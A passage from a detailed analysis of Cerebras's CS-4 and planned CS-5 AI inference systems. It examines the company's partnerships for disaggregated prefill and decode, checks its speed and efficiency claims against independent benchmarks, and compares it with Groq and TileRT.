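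Amazon was the first partner. On 13 March 2026, Amazon (2026) announced a system that would use Trainium, its own AI chip, for prefill and the CS-3 for decode. Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter network would connect them, and customers would get access through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Amazon said the system would launch "in the next couple of months". By August, Cerebras expected to bring disaggregated inference to Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027, more than half a year later than Amazon had indicated.

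In November, Talpade listed Amazon among four early-access partners that could already use the technology in their own deployments. The CS-4 should also fit into Amazon's data centres more easily than the CS-3. Xie and colleagues suspect that Cerebras designed the replaceable network module largely for Amazon, which would want its own network cards on the machine.

AMD followed on 23 July with Helios, a rack of its Instinct GPUs. AMD (2026) said Cerebras would install Helios racks in its own data centres and offer the joint system through its cloud in the second half of the year. Cerebras later narrowed this to the fourth quarter. It met that date. On 17 November, Talpade reported that AMD Instinct GPUs were processing prompts for CS-3s on Cerebras's public service. Talpade did not mention Helios, so the GPUs may have been in other AMD machines.

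On 1 December, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a multiyear collaboration. The first version of their joint system uses Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, for prefill and the CS-3 for decode. Dynamo, Nvidia's open-source inference software, coordinates the two. The companies said installation in customers' data centres had begun and the system would reach Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year. Their 2027 roadmap adds Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, the CS-4 and the CS-5.

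Nvidia is an unlikely partner because it also sells a competing decode chip, the LPU, based on technology from the start-up Groq. Like Cerebras's processor, the LPU relies on SRAM. *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* (Amir, 2026) contrasts that purchase with AMD's decision to find a partner instead. Nvidia has not explained how it will divide the market between the LPU and Cerebras, but it sells GPUs for prefill alongside either one.

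The partnerships open a larger market to Cerebras. According to 杨's *Cerebras电话会*, a Chinese report on the August earnings call, managers said customers could keep their existing GPUs and add wafers to them. Talpade says partners can also license just the decode software and keep their own routing and prefill systems.

### Five times the throughput of what?

Cerebras published the fivefold figure before anyone had measured it. In March, it wrote in *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) that it expected five times the token throughput with Trainium. In July, AMD announced "up to 5x" the tokens per second per watt with Helios. According to a footnote, AMD and Cerebras got this figure by modelling performance on Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model. eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* rightly called the design unproven outside company modelling.

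On 14 November, Cerebras measured a fivefold gain in throughput per megawatt after switching a shared gpt-oss-120b service from CS-3s alone to CS-3s with AMD GPUs. Talpade reports no loss of generation speed. The baseline is Cerebras hardware doing both phases, so the result does not show how the combination compares with GPUs alone at the same power.

Some simple arithmetic shows where such a gain could come from. Let $f$ be the share of the wafers' working time that prefill takes up, and let $g$ be how many times as much prefill the GPUs can do for the same power. Moving all the prefill to GPUs then raises throughput per watt by

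$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/g}$$

With the MeshRT value of 22 for $g$, the gain depends heavily on $f$:

| Share of wafer time spent on prefill | Gain from moving it to GPUs |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.9 times |
| 75% | 3.5 times |
| 84% | 5 times |
| 90% | 7.1 times |

So a fivefold gain is plausible if the wafers had been spending most of their time processing prompts, which could easily happen with long documents or code. A service that answers short questions with long chains of reasoning would gain far less. Under the formula, the gain also cannot exceed $g$, so if moving prefill explains the whole result, the GPUs must be at least five times as efficient at prefill as the CS-3 running Cerebras's own production software.

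The measurement is real evidence, but narrow. Cerebras's chart covers just over four hours on one Saturday and a single model much smaller than Kimi. Talpade does not give prompt and answer lengths or absolute throughput. A live service also produces only the tokens customers request, and it is unclear whether demand rose that afternoon or Cerebras handled similar demand with fewer wafers. It is also a little odd that the stated gain is the same round number for Trainium, Helios and the November system, since it should vary with the prefill chip, the model and the customers.

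Nvidia's release promises greater throughput per megawatt but gives no number. GeekRadar noted that the fivefold result comes from the AMD system and that the Nvidia announcement has no equivalent for GB300 racks. (The tenfold gain per watt that Cerebras claims for the CS-4 is a separate figure.)

Even a fivefold gain would not make wafers the cheapest way to produce tokens at low speeds. In the MeshRT tests, GPUs tuned for throughput nearly matched the wafers in decode and far outperformed them in prefill, so an operator whose customers don't mind waiting has little reason to add wafers. The partners seem to agree. AMD presents the joint system as a product for the ultra-low-latency market and Helios alone as the basis for everything else, while Nvidia places its version in the "premium range".

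### Splitting every layer

Moving prefill to GPUs doesn't solve one of the wafer's main problems, which is that the KV cache has to fit in SRAM during decode. Four wafers running Llama 3.1 70B have room for only one 100,000-token conversation.

A different split could avoid this. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which reads the KV cache, and a feed-forward part, which contains the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. In attention–feed-forward disaggregation, GPUs keep the KV cache in their much larger HBM and compute attention, while the wafers hold the feed-forward weights. Xie and colleagues say that Cerebras claims to support this method and that Nvidia is positioning its Groq chips for the same role.

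The drawback is that each token has to cross the network twice per layer, once in each direction. Llama 3.1 70B would need 160 crossings per token, which would take 0.48 milliseconds at the CS-4's switched delay of about 3 microseconds each. The GPUs also have to read the conversation's 32.8-gigabyte cache for every token, which takes at least 0.21 milliseconds if eight Rubin GPUs share the work. Together these delays limit a user to about 1,400 tokens per second, not counting the time either machine spends on arithmetic, unless speculative decoding produces several tokens per pass.

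That would still be very fast for such a long conversation, and the GPUs could store many more of them. But this method gives up some of the wafer's speed to gain memory. A diagram in Talpade's post ranks its generation speed below that of the prefill–decode split, which the production system uses. Faster links would make the method more attractive. Nvidia and Cerebras say they are exploring NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's high-speed connections, but they have not announced a product based on it.

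### The ratio problem

Xie and colleagues object that an operator fixes the ratio of prefill to decode hardware when it orders the machines. The machines may run for five years or more, while customers' habits change much faster. In a data centre with only GPUs, the operator can switch any machine between prefill and decode.

Suppose an operator buys enough GPUs and wafers for 100 requests per second. If answers double in length, the wafers can handle only 50 requests per second, and half the GPUs sit idle. If prompts double in length instead, the GPUs become the bottleneck and half the wafers sit idle.

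Such shifts do happen. Xie and colleagues describe how reasoning models increased the amount of decode because they write long chains of thought before answering. Coding agents then reduced the amount of prefill because operators could reuse the cache from earlier steps. Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* reports that the pattern of inputs and outputs on one service "changed drastically again" after a public launch, and engineers had to retune the system.

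Nvidia's design partly addresses the objection. Operators can move GPUs from other work in the data centre to process prompts for the wafers when prompts get longer, and move some back when they get shorter. This works best for a large cloud company that always has other jobs for GPUs. AMD's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium also allow this, since they too can run models without Cerebras.

However, the number of wafers stays fixed, and both shifts that Xie and colleagues describe increased the need for decode relative to prefill. An operator in that position can find other work for its surplus GPUs but still has too few wafers. It can either let GPUs decode some requests at ordinary GPU speed or order more wafers and wait for them. Having too many wafers is probably the more expensive mistake, because each one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and their main alternative use is prefill, the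 job they do worst.

Disaggregation also makes the service harder to run. Cerebras engineers acknowledged in a talk abstract for QCon SF, a software conference, that the higher throughput comes "at the cost of turning inference into a fundamentally distributed systems problem". A fault in the GPUs, the network or the wafers can now interrupt an answer, and the operator must keep two companies' hardware and software working together as both change.

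## How well supported are the speed and efficiency claims?

Only one of the four headline claims for the CS-4 is a plain measurement, and Cerebras took it itself:

| Claim | Compared with | Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 4,400 tokens per second per user | Nothing | gpt-oss-120b | Cerebras's own test |
| Up to 30 times as fast | Unnamed GPU systems | gpt-oss-120b in the press release, several models in the launch post | Artificial Analysis data and Cerebras's own tests |
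| Up to twice as fast | CS-3 | Not stated | Internal tests and projections |
| Up to 10 times the throughput per watt | CS-3 | Not stated | Internal tests and projections |

Cerebras repeated the three comparisons at Hot Chips a week after the launch. ServeTheHome's report of the talk includes no test conditions for any of them.

### Thirty times as fast as what?

The 30-fold claim implies that the unnamed GPU system gave each user about 147 tokens per second. Both systems received identical prompts, but Cerebras did not say how many users each was serving or whether both used the same number format.

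Artificial Analysis measures the speed of services that anyone can buy. No such service could have been running on the CS-4 at launch, because Cerebras had not yet shipped any CS-4s. The chart is credited to both companies, most likely because Artificial Analysis supplied the GPU speeds and Cerebras supplied its own. If so, it compares commercial services that were also handling other customers' requests with a machine in Cerebras's own test setup. Cerebras still called the result "the fastest inference available in production".

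The baseline for the 30-fold claim is probably a typical GPU service rather than a fast one, though Cerebras has not confirmed this. The press release attributes the 30-fold lead to doubling the CS-3's speed, which implies that the CS-3's lead was about 15-fold. That is close to the figure in an earlier post, where Cerebras claimed that its gpt-oss-120b service ran at 16 times the speed of the median GPU cloud.

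Faster GPU services did exist. In April 2026, Eigen AI delivered 681 tokens per second on this model and Fireworks 615, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Both companies run models on GPUs. Slower settings are also easy to find. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* ranks GPUs by total output when each user gets only 50 tokens per second. The CS-4's lead depends almost entirely on which of these one picks:

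| GPU baseline on gpt-oss-120b | Tokens/s per user | CS-4's lead at 4,400 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's ranking setting | 50 | 88 times |
| Cerebras's unnamed system (implied) | about 147 | 30 times |
| H200s tuned for speed in the MeshRT tests | 276 | 16 times |
| Fireworks, April 2026 | 615 | 7 times |
| Eigen AI, April 2026 | 681 | 6.5 times |

Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second in May. That was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU cloud and 23 times that of the median one, according to myainews' *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model Nearly 7x Faster Than GPU Clouds* (2026).

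There is a decent case for comparing Cerebras's systems with GPUs as operators ordinarily run them. On its product page, Cerebras specifies "production GPU systems", and customers can only buy the speeds that operators offer. GPU operators rarely offer the highest speeds because a GPU serving very few people wastes most of its capacity. Xie and colleagues put the theoretical limit for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at 200 tokens per second on frontier models, but they say nobody runs them that way and consider 100 realistic. A wafer wastes less of its capacity at high speeds. In the MeshRT tests, eight CS-3s served about 35 people at the same time, at 1,647 tokens per second each.

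Cerebras also argues that fast tokens are worth more than slow ones, which would make speed per user the right comparison. That is fair for customers who need speed, but they would look first at the fastest GPU service, and Cerebras's lead over that service is closer to 7-fold than 30-fold.

### Is the CS-4 twice as fast as the CS-3?

The hardware supports this claim better than any of the other comparisons, since both the clock and the links between wafers are faster.

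Cerebras's published speeds, however, show less than a doubling. In August 2025, Cerebras advertised 3,000 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b (insideHPC, *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model*, 2025). The CS-4's 4,400 is only about 1.5 times that. If Cerebras measured both in the same way, more than a third of the CS-3's time per token must have gone to things that a faster clock doesn't speed up. More likely, the two tests differed in prompts, software or number of users.

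Artificial Analysis measured the Cerebras service at 1,652 tokens per second in April 2026, 55% of the advertised speed. The CS-4 would be 2.7 times as fast as that, but this comparison is no better, because it sets a company's own test against a shared service. If a CS-4 service also delivered 55% of its advertised speed, users would get about 2,400 tokens per second, still more than three times what Eigen AI offered.

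The figure of 4,400 tokens per second is itself believable. Research software reached 1,650 to 1,750 tokens per second on the CS-3 without speculative decoding, so the faster clock alone should bring it to around 3,400. Cerebras would need only a modest further gain from better software or speculative decoding.

It is harder to judge how much hardware that speed requires. The model needs at least two wafers and used eight in the MeshRT tests, but Cerebras has not said how many it used for the 4,400 result. Irrational Analysis, whose author owns Cerebras shares, complained that a launch slide also omitted the number of wafers, and criticized the vertical axis of one of the charts even more strongly.

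### Where could a tenfold gain per watt come from?

The new rack's performance per watt is at most about 30% better than the CS-3's, and Xie and colleagues estimate that it is barely better at all.

The Next Web found the tenfold claim plausible because a CS-4 rack draws about half as much power as the latest AMD and Nvidia racks. The Next Web misunderstood the claim, which compares the CS-4 with Cerebras's own CS-3, not with GPUs.

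Disaggregation is a more likely explanation for the tenfold claim. SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026) reports that Cerebras was already promoting a fivefold gain from disaggregation in late July. The tenfold claim came three weeks later, and a fivefold gain combined with a doubling would make ten. Cerebras credits the tenfold gain to "the CS-4 solution" and describes the pairing with other chips in the next part of its launch post, but it never says that the figure includes those chips.

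The fivefold gain is already per watt, so it can't simply be multiplied by the CS-4's doubled speed, which comes with nearly doubled power. The CS-4's speed per watt improves by a factor of only 1.1, for a combined gain of 5.5 times.

A second doubling appears if one compares the machines at the same speed per user. The CS-3 figures from the MeshRT tests show how this works:

1. Eight CS-3s produced 58,305 tokens per second in total when each user got 1,647, and 158,701 when each user got 564.
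2. Suppose the doubled clock doubles every one of these numbers. Eight Turbo wafers would then produce about 117,000 tokens per second at 3,294 per user, and about 317,000 at 1,128 per user.
3. An operator who wants to give each user 1,647 can now choose a setting between those two. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives a total of roughly 223,000.
4. That is 3.8 times the CS-3's total at the same speed per user, for 1.8 to 2 times the power, so throughput per watt is about twice as high.

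The CS-3 had to run at its fast, wasteful setting to reach 1,647 tokens per second. The CS-4 reaches it with speed to spare and can use the rest to serve more people. Multiplying this doubling by the fivefold gain gives ten. (It is closer to 8.5 if one allows for the GPUs, whose power use for prefill stays the same.)

This explanation fits Cerebras's statement that the CS-4 "shifts the inference Pareto frontier", the curve of the best throughput available at each speed. But it is still an inference, because Cerebras has not published its calculation and the interpolation rests on two points, both partly estimated. A different workload could also produce the number. If a CS-3 spent 94% of its time on prompts, moving that work to GPUs would yield a tenfold gain even without the CS-4.

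On either explanation, CS-3 owners can also get most of the gain. The fivefold gain Talpade reported in November came from CS-3s with AMD GPUs. An operator who already has that combination could expect the CS-4 to roughly double throughput per watt at high speeds. But if the operator only gives the same number of users faster answers, throughput per watt would hardly change.

### What have outsiders measured?

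No outside tester appears to have published results for a CS-4 by early December 2026. The December announcement with Nvidia included no benchmarks or power figures, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026).

The best independent evidence is about Cerebras's existing service. By November, Artificial Analysis had begun to rank services by the time they take to finish an average task from its set of AI tests. This includes the wait before the answer starts. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 15 services, including these:

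| Service | Minutes per task | Accuracy against reference | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 0.9 | 92% | 0.7% |
| SambaNova | 3.0 | 99% | 3.8% |
| Groq | 3.5 | 90% | 4.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 3.8 | 97% | 1.7% |
| Google Vertex (the median) | 6.4 | 78% | 0.0% |
| DeepInfra | 77.4 | 98% | 24.0% |

Cerebras was the fastest, at more than three times the speed of its nearest rival, SambaNova, which also builds its own chips. It was about 7 times as fast as the median service. If the CS-4 halved the whole 0.9 minutes, it would be about 14 times as fast as the median. Cerebras could also truthfully advertise "up to 86 times faster" based on DeepInfra's result, but an "up to" figure reflects only the largest gap, so readers would learn little about either company from it.

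The accuracy column compares each service's test results with those of a reference version of the same model. It helps in interpreting the speeds because a service can run faster by storing the model in a coarser number format, which makes it somewhat less accurate. Cerebras's 92% was the fourth lowest of the 15 services. This does not prove that Cerebras used a coarser format, since software faults can also lower a score. But the ranking is less favorable than the one in Cerebras's earlier post, where its service tied for first on a mathematics test. Cerebras was also the most expensive per task.

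There is much less evidence for larger models. In November, gpt-oss-120b was the only model on Artificial Analysis' page about Cerebras. Artificial Analysis measured the Kimi result in May, but the figure of up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI. The Next Web says this is roughly 14 times OpenAI's normal speed, which implies about 54 tokens per second for the standard service. OpenAI sets the standard speed to serve many people cheaply, so GPUs could run the model faster than that.

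### The fastest alternatives

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is the closest competitor in design. Each of its chips has about 500 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM, and a rack holds 256 of them. A rack therefore has 128 gigabytes of SRAM, almost the same as the CS-4's 132, but its bandwidth is 40 petabytes per second, compared with the CS-4's 130.

At Hot Chips, Nvidia presented an Artificial Analysis test in which the Groq system reached 3,431 tokens per second on Google's Gemma 4 31B with a 100,000-token context. The next-fastest service reached 870. Tom's Hardware points out that the test conditions were unequal. Artificial Analysis sent the Groq system 50 requests, one after another, over a private connection that no other customer was using, while the other services were open to the public and handled many customers at once.

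Nvidia also showed 10,996 tokens per second on the same model in its own demonstration. Igor Arsovski, the Nvidia vice-president who gave the talk, labelled that figure "self-reported". Cerebras (2026) has set a target of 10,000 tokens per second on this model for the CS-5.

It is impossible to say whether Groq's 3,431 is a better result than the CS-4's 4,400. Gemma 4 31B is a dense model, so every token uses all its weights. At 8 bits each, that is 31 gigabytes per token, about six times as much as gpt-oss-120b needs, and the long context adds a large KV cache. Groq therefore had the harder task, but it served only one user, and Cerebras has not said how many it served.

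Nvidia did not show results for a trillion-parameter model, where memory capacity becomes the main problem. With 4-bit weights, such a model would need about 1,000 Groq chips in four racks, or four CS-4 racks. Groq's links are faster, at 0.35 microseconds from chip to chip, but a token would cross many more of them.

TileRT takes the opposite approach and tries to get similar speeds out of ordinary GPUs. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, and loses time starting and stopping each one. TileRT compiles the whole of decode into a single program that stays on the GPU. Some parts of the chip fetch data while others calculate, and one GPU in a group can do a different job from the rest. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs*, tested it on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. They used eight of Nvidia's B200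 GPUs and GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai:

| Prompt length | TileRT, 8-bit | Best other GPU result, 8-bit | Best other GPU result, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 494 tokens/s | 136 tokens/s | 256 tokens/s |
| 8,000 tokens | 340 tokens/s | 114 tokens/s | 181 tokens/s |

These results undercut an estimate that SemiAnalysis published nine days later. Xie and colleagues expected the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second on frontier models and concluded that it would be 20 to 40 times as fast as Blackwell GPUs. But the B200, a Blackwell GPU, had already far exceeded their theoretical limit of 200 tokens per second. At 4,000 tokens per second, the CS-4 would be 8 to 12 times as fast as TileRT.

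Even the 4,000 figure looks high, because it depends on the CS-3 reaching 2,000 on frontier models, about twice the best public result. Doubling that result, 981 on Kimi, gives 1,962 for a CS-4, or four to six times TileRT's speed. This comparison uses two different models, so it is only a rough guide, but it is probably a better one than "up to 30 times" for a buyer who wants the fastest possible answers from a large model.

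TileRT is fast, but it handles only one request at a time on eight GPUs, while Cerebras can serve dozens of people at high speed on the same wafers. Each new model also takes a lot of engineering work to support, and in August the public version of TileRT supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Shan and colleagues accept that no software can make a GPU exceed the speed limit set by its memory.

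An operator that already owns GPUs can set a few aside for TileRT and return them to other work when demand falls. Xiaomi and Z.ai use it this way for the fast versions of their models. Shan and colleagues think most buyers need only a fast option within their existing fleet, not a separate machine.

### Why speed comparisons mislead

The number of users usually affects these figures most. In one GPU setup that Shan and colleagues describe, raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A company can therefore show its own machine at the fast end of that range and a competitor's at the slow end, and both numbers will be correct. To avoid this problem, SemiAnalysis recommends comparing the throughput of systems at the same speed per user.

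On short prompts, the best conventional GPU speed for GLM-5 was almost twice as high with 4-bit weights as with 8-bit weights. TileRT beat the 4-bit systems even though it did not yet support 4-bit weights and so had to read about twice as much data per token.

A speed measured on a short question may be a poor guide to the speed a programmer sees, because longer prompts slow a model down. TileRT lost 31% of its speed when the prompt grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and real coding work involves far more text. SemiAnalysis's newer benchmark, AgentX, replays recorded sessions from coding agents, with a median input of 140,000 tokens.

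With speculative decoding, speed also depends on the kind of text being generated. If the draft model guesses four tokens per pass, a drop in its success rate from 80% to 60% cuts the average output from 3.4 tokens per pass to 2.3. The same machine can therefore look almost 50% faster on predictable text, such as routine code, than on unusual prose.

Cerebras's identical prompts would solve the last two problems if both systems used equally good draft models, but they don't control for the number of users or the number format. A convincing test would use the same model, number format and prompts on both systems and report throughput per watt over the full range of speeds, including the power used by any GPUs that handle prefill. InferenceX already does most of this for GPUs. In August, Shan and colleagues listed Nvidia's Vera Rubin, Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI455X as the next systems to be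 added, but did not list a Cerebras system.

GPUs are also improving quickly. NVIDIA reports that in preview tests on AgentX, its Vera Rubin racks delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of its GB300 racks. This figure is not comparable to Cerebras's 30, because it compares two generations of GPU on total output rather than speed for one user. A lead over Blackwell GPUs may still be much smaller against Rubin, and Cerebras did not name the GPUs in its own test, so buyers cannot tell which generation the CS-4 was compared with.

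## What does Cerebras promise for 2027?

By the time many customers have a CS-4, Cerebras plans to be selling its successor. The CS-5 is due in 2027, with a new generation of the wafer-scale engine in the same Nexus rack. NVIDIA still listed it for that year in the joint roadmap of 1 December. Cerebras set these targets at Hot Chips:

| Target | Models it applies to |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 output tokens per second per user | Leading open models, such as gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B |
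| Up to 5,000 output tokens per second per user | The largest frontier models, such as Kimi and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 3 million tokens per second per megawatt | The same large models |
| "Interactive speeds", with no number | Models with more than 50 trillion parameters |

The last row adds little, because Cerebras (2026) already promises more than 1,000 tokens per second at that size on the CS-4's product page. The target for Gemma 4 31B is also less striking than it looks, because Nvidia's Groq system exceeded it in Nvidia's own demonstration at the same conference.

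Cerebras has disclosed very little about the chip itself. It says it designed the new engine together with Nexus, but it has not given the manufacturing process, the number of transistors or cores, the memory, the clock speed or the power. "New" does not necessarily mean a new design, because Cerebras (2026) also described the CS-4's engines as new in its August press release, although they have the same design as the WSE-3. However, it promises a "next-generation WSE" for the CS-5, which is a stronger commitment, and Gear Live and The Next Web both expect new silicon.

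### Four times as fast as what?

When the CS-4 launched, Cerebras chief executive Andrew Feldman gave Reuters a simpler version of the plan. He wants Cerebras to be "four times as fast" by the end of 2027 as it is "now", with 20 times the throughput, according to The Next Web's account of the interview. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* applies both figures to future systems, so they probably don't measure the growth of Cerebras's whole fleet.

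"Now" meant August 2026, when Cerebras was running CS-3s and had yet to ship a CS-4. The CS-3 is the only baseline that fits the other targets. Four times the CS-4's 4,400 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b would be 17,600, far above the 10,000 that Cerebras wants from the CS-5. Starting from the CS-3, one doubling with the CS-4 and another with the CS-5 make four. That also matches the company's stated aim of doubling speed every year for the next several years, if each year's machine counts as one doubling. (By the calendar, 16 months of yearly doubling would give only about 2.5 times.)

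The targets for individual models are less tidy:

| Model | CS-3, tokens/s | CS-4, tokens/s | CS-5 target | CS-5 against CS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3,000 | 4,400 | 10,000 | 3.3 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 981 | about 1,960 if it doubles | 5,000 | 5.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 | about 1,500 if it doubles | 5,000 | 6.7 times |

The CS-3 figures come from different kinds of test, and only the Kimi result, which VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reported, was independently verified. Even so, the CS-5 would have to be 2.3 to 3.3 times as fast as the CS-4 on these models. Because the target is worded as "up to", Cerebras could meet it on one large model and miss it on another. Cerebras also did not say which version of Kimi it meant. It calls Kimi a "multi-trillion-parameter" model, but K2.6 has one trillion parameters.

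Neither report gives a unit for Feldman's twentyfold figure. If it means throughput per watt, it equals the tenfold gain Cerebras claims for the CS-4, doubled. It also equals the fourfold speed multiplied by the "up to 5x" that AMD expects from moving prefill to GPUs. These explanations overlap, because the tenfold claim probably already includes disaggregation. CS-3s also benefit from disaggregation, so a large part of the improvement may not require a CS-5.

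### Can 600 people share a megawatt at full speed?

If the top speed and the top throughput held together on a large model, one megawatt would serve

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000\ \text{tokens/s}}{5{,}000\ \text{tokens/s per user}} = 600\ \text{users}$$

and each token would cost

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{joules/s}}{3{,}000{,}000\ \text{tokens/s}} \approx 0.33\ \text{joules}$$

A 1,000-token answer would take a fifth of a second and use about 333 joules, as much as a 10-watt light bulb does in half a minute.

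ServeTheHome's live report leaves out "per second", so a reader could take the figure to mean 3 million tokens per megawatt-hour and calculate 1,200 joules per token, which is 3,600 times too many. The report also puts the figure next to the speed of 10,000 tokens per second, although that speed is for much smaller models.

Cerebras lists 5,000 tokens per second per user and 3 million tokens per second per megawatt in the same sentence, but does not claim to reach both at once. On existing wafers, raising the speed for each user lowers total output. In the MeshRT tests of gpt-oss-120b, CS-3s tuned for speed produced 37% of the total they produced when tuned for throughput. If the CS-5 behaved the same way and reached 3 million at its throughput setting, it would produce about 1.1 million at its speed setting, enough for 220 users per megawatt at 5,000 each. At the throughput setting, about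 1,750 users could share the megawatt, each getting about 1,700 tokens per second.

By a rough estimate, a CS-5 system running Kimi K2.6 with one user per layer would reach a fifth of the target of 3 million tokens per second per megawatt. If a CS-5 wafer has the same memory and power as a CS-4 wafer, the model would fit on 12 wafers drawing 520 kilowatts. With 60 layers, the system would serve 60 people and produce 300,000 tokens per second, or about 580,000 per megawatt. To reach the target, the 12 wafers would have to serve about 312 people at the same speed, or about five per layer.

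Cerebras could perhaps divide each layer into several steps and process a different user's token in each. But the weights would leave only 28 gigabytes of SRAM for all 312 KV caches, or about 90 megabytes per user, and long conversations need much more. If each user had 3.4 gigabytes, as in the SemiAnalysis example for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the machine would need 36 wafers, and its throughput would fall to about 1 million tokens per second per megawatt. The operator could keep the caches on GPUs instead, but that would reduce speed somewhat.

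The target also requires a lot of arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, so 3 million tokens per second take about 190 petaflops. A megawatt of CS-4 wafers has roughly 720 petaflops on ordinary data, so the wafers would have to use 27% of their peak. In the MeshRT throughput test, the CS-3s used far less, about 1.3%. Much of the waste comes from mixture-of-experts models, because the cores that hold an expert's weights are idle while the router picks other experts. Cerebras's production software may do much better than this research software.

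The 3 million target would be far easier to reach if it included input tokens, because a coding agent may send 100,000 tokens to get 1,000 back. Cerebras specifies "output tokens" for its speed targets but only "tokens" for this one. The company also did not say whether the megawatt includes cooling or the GPUs that process prompts.

### Why a new process adds little memory

Cerebras used a finer manufacturing process for each generation from the WSE-1 to the WSE-3, so TSMC's 3- or 2-nanometre process looks like the natural next step. The move would make logic, the circuits that do arithmetic and control the chip, smaller and more efficient, but it would improve SRAM much less.

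An SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit. Four hold the bit by keeping one another in a fixed state, and two connect the cell to the wires that read and write it. The WSE-3's 44 gigabytes of SRAM hold 352 billion bits, so the cells alone use about 2.1 trillion of its 4 trillion transistors.

In recent processes, chipmakers have shrunk logic partly by using fewer fins, the thin vertical strips of silicon that carry current, in each transistor. The densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor, so they couldn't shrink this way. An SRAM cell also works only if its transistors are closely matched. Random differences between transistors grow as the transistors get smaller, and a badly matched cell can lose its bit when the processor reads it. With 352 billion cells, a failure rate of one in a billion would mean 352 bad bits.

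Xie and colleagues say this problem affects Cerebras more than perhaps any other company. SRAM stopped shrinking between 5 nanometres and the common version of 3 nanometres, and they expect no improvement at 2 nanometres or beyond.

A denser process could still help indirectly. Suppose logic becomes 1.6 times as dense while SRAM stays the same size, and that memory takes up half of today's wafer. Cerebras could then choose between more memory and more cores:

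| Share of the wafer used for memory | SRAM | Core circuits compared with the WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 GB | 1.6 times |
| 60% | 53 GB | 1.3 times |
| 69% | about 60 GB | The same |

Even the last option adds less than 40% more memory. Kimi K2.6 would fit on nine wafers instead of 12, which is useful but does not change how the machine works. Gear Live reports that Cerebras said at Hot Chips that logic and memory already fill the whole wafer. A much larger increase will have to wait for the DRAM in the CS-6.

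The CS-5 may not use a newer process. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras told investors that it benefits from not using 3-nanometre manufacturing, which is in short supply. With a 3-nanometre CS-5, Cerebras would lose that advantage and have to compete with GPU makers for factory capacity. Another 5-nanometre wafer would be easier to obtain, but nearly all the improvement would have to come from a better design.

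### Where the speed could come from

Raising the clock again is the least promising route. Futurum described the doubled power per chip as the CS-4's "primary performance unlock". Doubling it again on 5-nanometre silicon would take about 90 kilowatts per wafer and produce nearly 200 watts of heat per square centimetre. That might double the speed, but each token would take about as much energy as it does now. A newer process would help more, because its transistors need less energy to do the same work.

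Faster links would make much difference only for the largest models. At 5,000 tokens per second, each token can take 200 microseconds, so a pass can take 600 microseconds if speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass. A model like Kimi needs twelve hops, which take only 24 microseconds at the CS-4's best delay of 2 microseconds each, so nearly all of its improvement must come from inside the wafers. Still assuming three tokens per pass, the computation there would take about 1.5 milliseconds on a CS-4, and the CS-5 would have to do it 2.6 times as fast. For a 10-trillion-parameter model, 114 hops would take 228 microseconds, more than a third of the pass.

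Cerebras is also developing optical connections with Ranovus. According to Xie and colleagues, the plan is to bond a whole wafer of optical components to the processor, so that data can leave from the surface instead of the edges. This would give the wafer much more external bandwidth, which could help load KV caches faster. But optical components are sensitive to temperature, and these would sit directly against a very hot chip. Cerebras told the analysts that the project was for scientific computing and has not linked it to the CS-5.

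A redesigned core seems more likely to matter. The WSE-3 has the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, while Nvidia's GPUs are much faster at 4 bits, which many operators now use. Circuits for fast 4-bit arithmetic would let the CS-5 do more work per joule, particularly when it serves many people at once. This is a guess, but such a redesign would address one of the WSE-3's clearest weaknesses without adding memory.

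Software may contribute as much as the chip to Cerebras's 2027 target. In October 2024, Cerebras said it had tripled its speed on Meta's Llama 70B with a single software release. Feldman said GPU makers needed two to three years and a new hardware generation for the same gain. Another improvement like that could get Cerebras part of the way to its target on existing machines. CS-4 owners would benefit too, so the CS-5 would be less of an upgrade.

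### How earlier promises turned out

Cerebras has released new wafers about as slowly as new GPUs arrived in Feldman's comparison. The WSE-1 came out in 2019, the WSE-2 in 2021 and the WSE-3 in March 2024. A new wafer in 2027 would fit that pace, about three years after the WSE-3. Cerebras has never come close to releasing a new wafer every year, so doubling speed annually will require other improvements between wafers, like those to the CS-4's clock speed and power supply.

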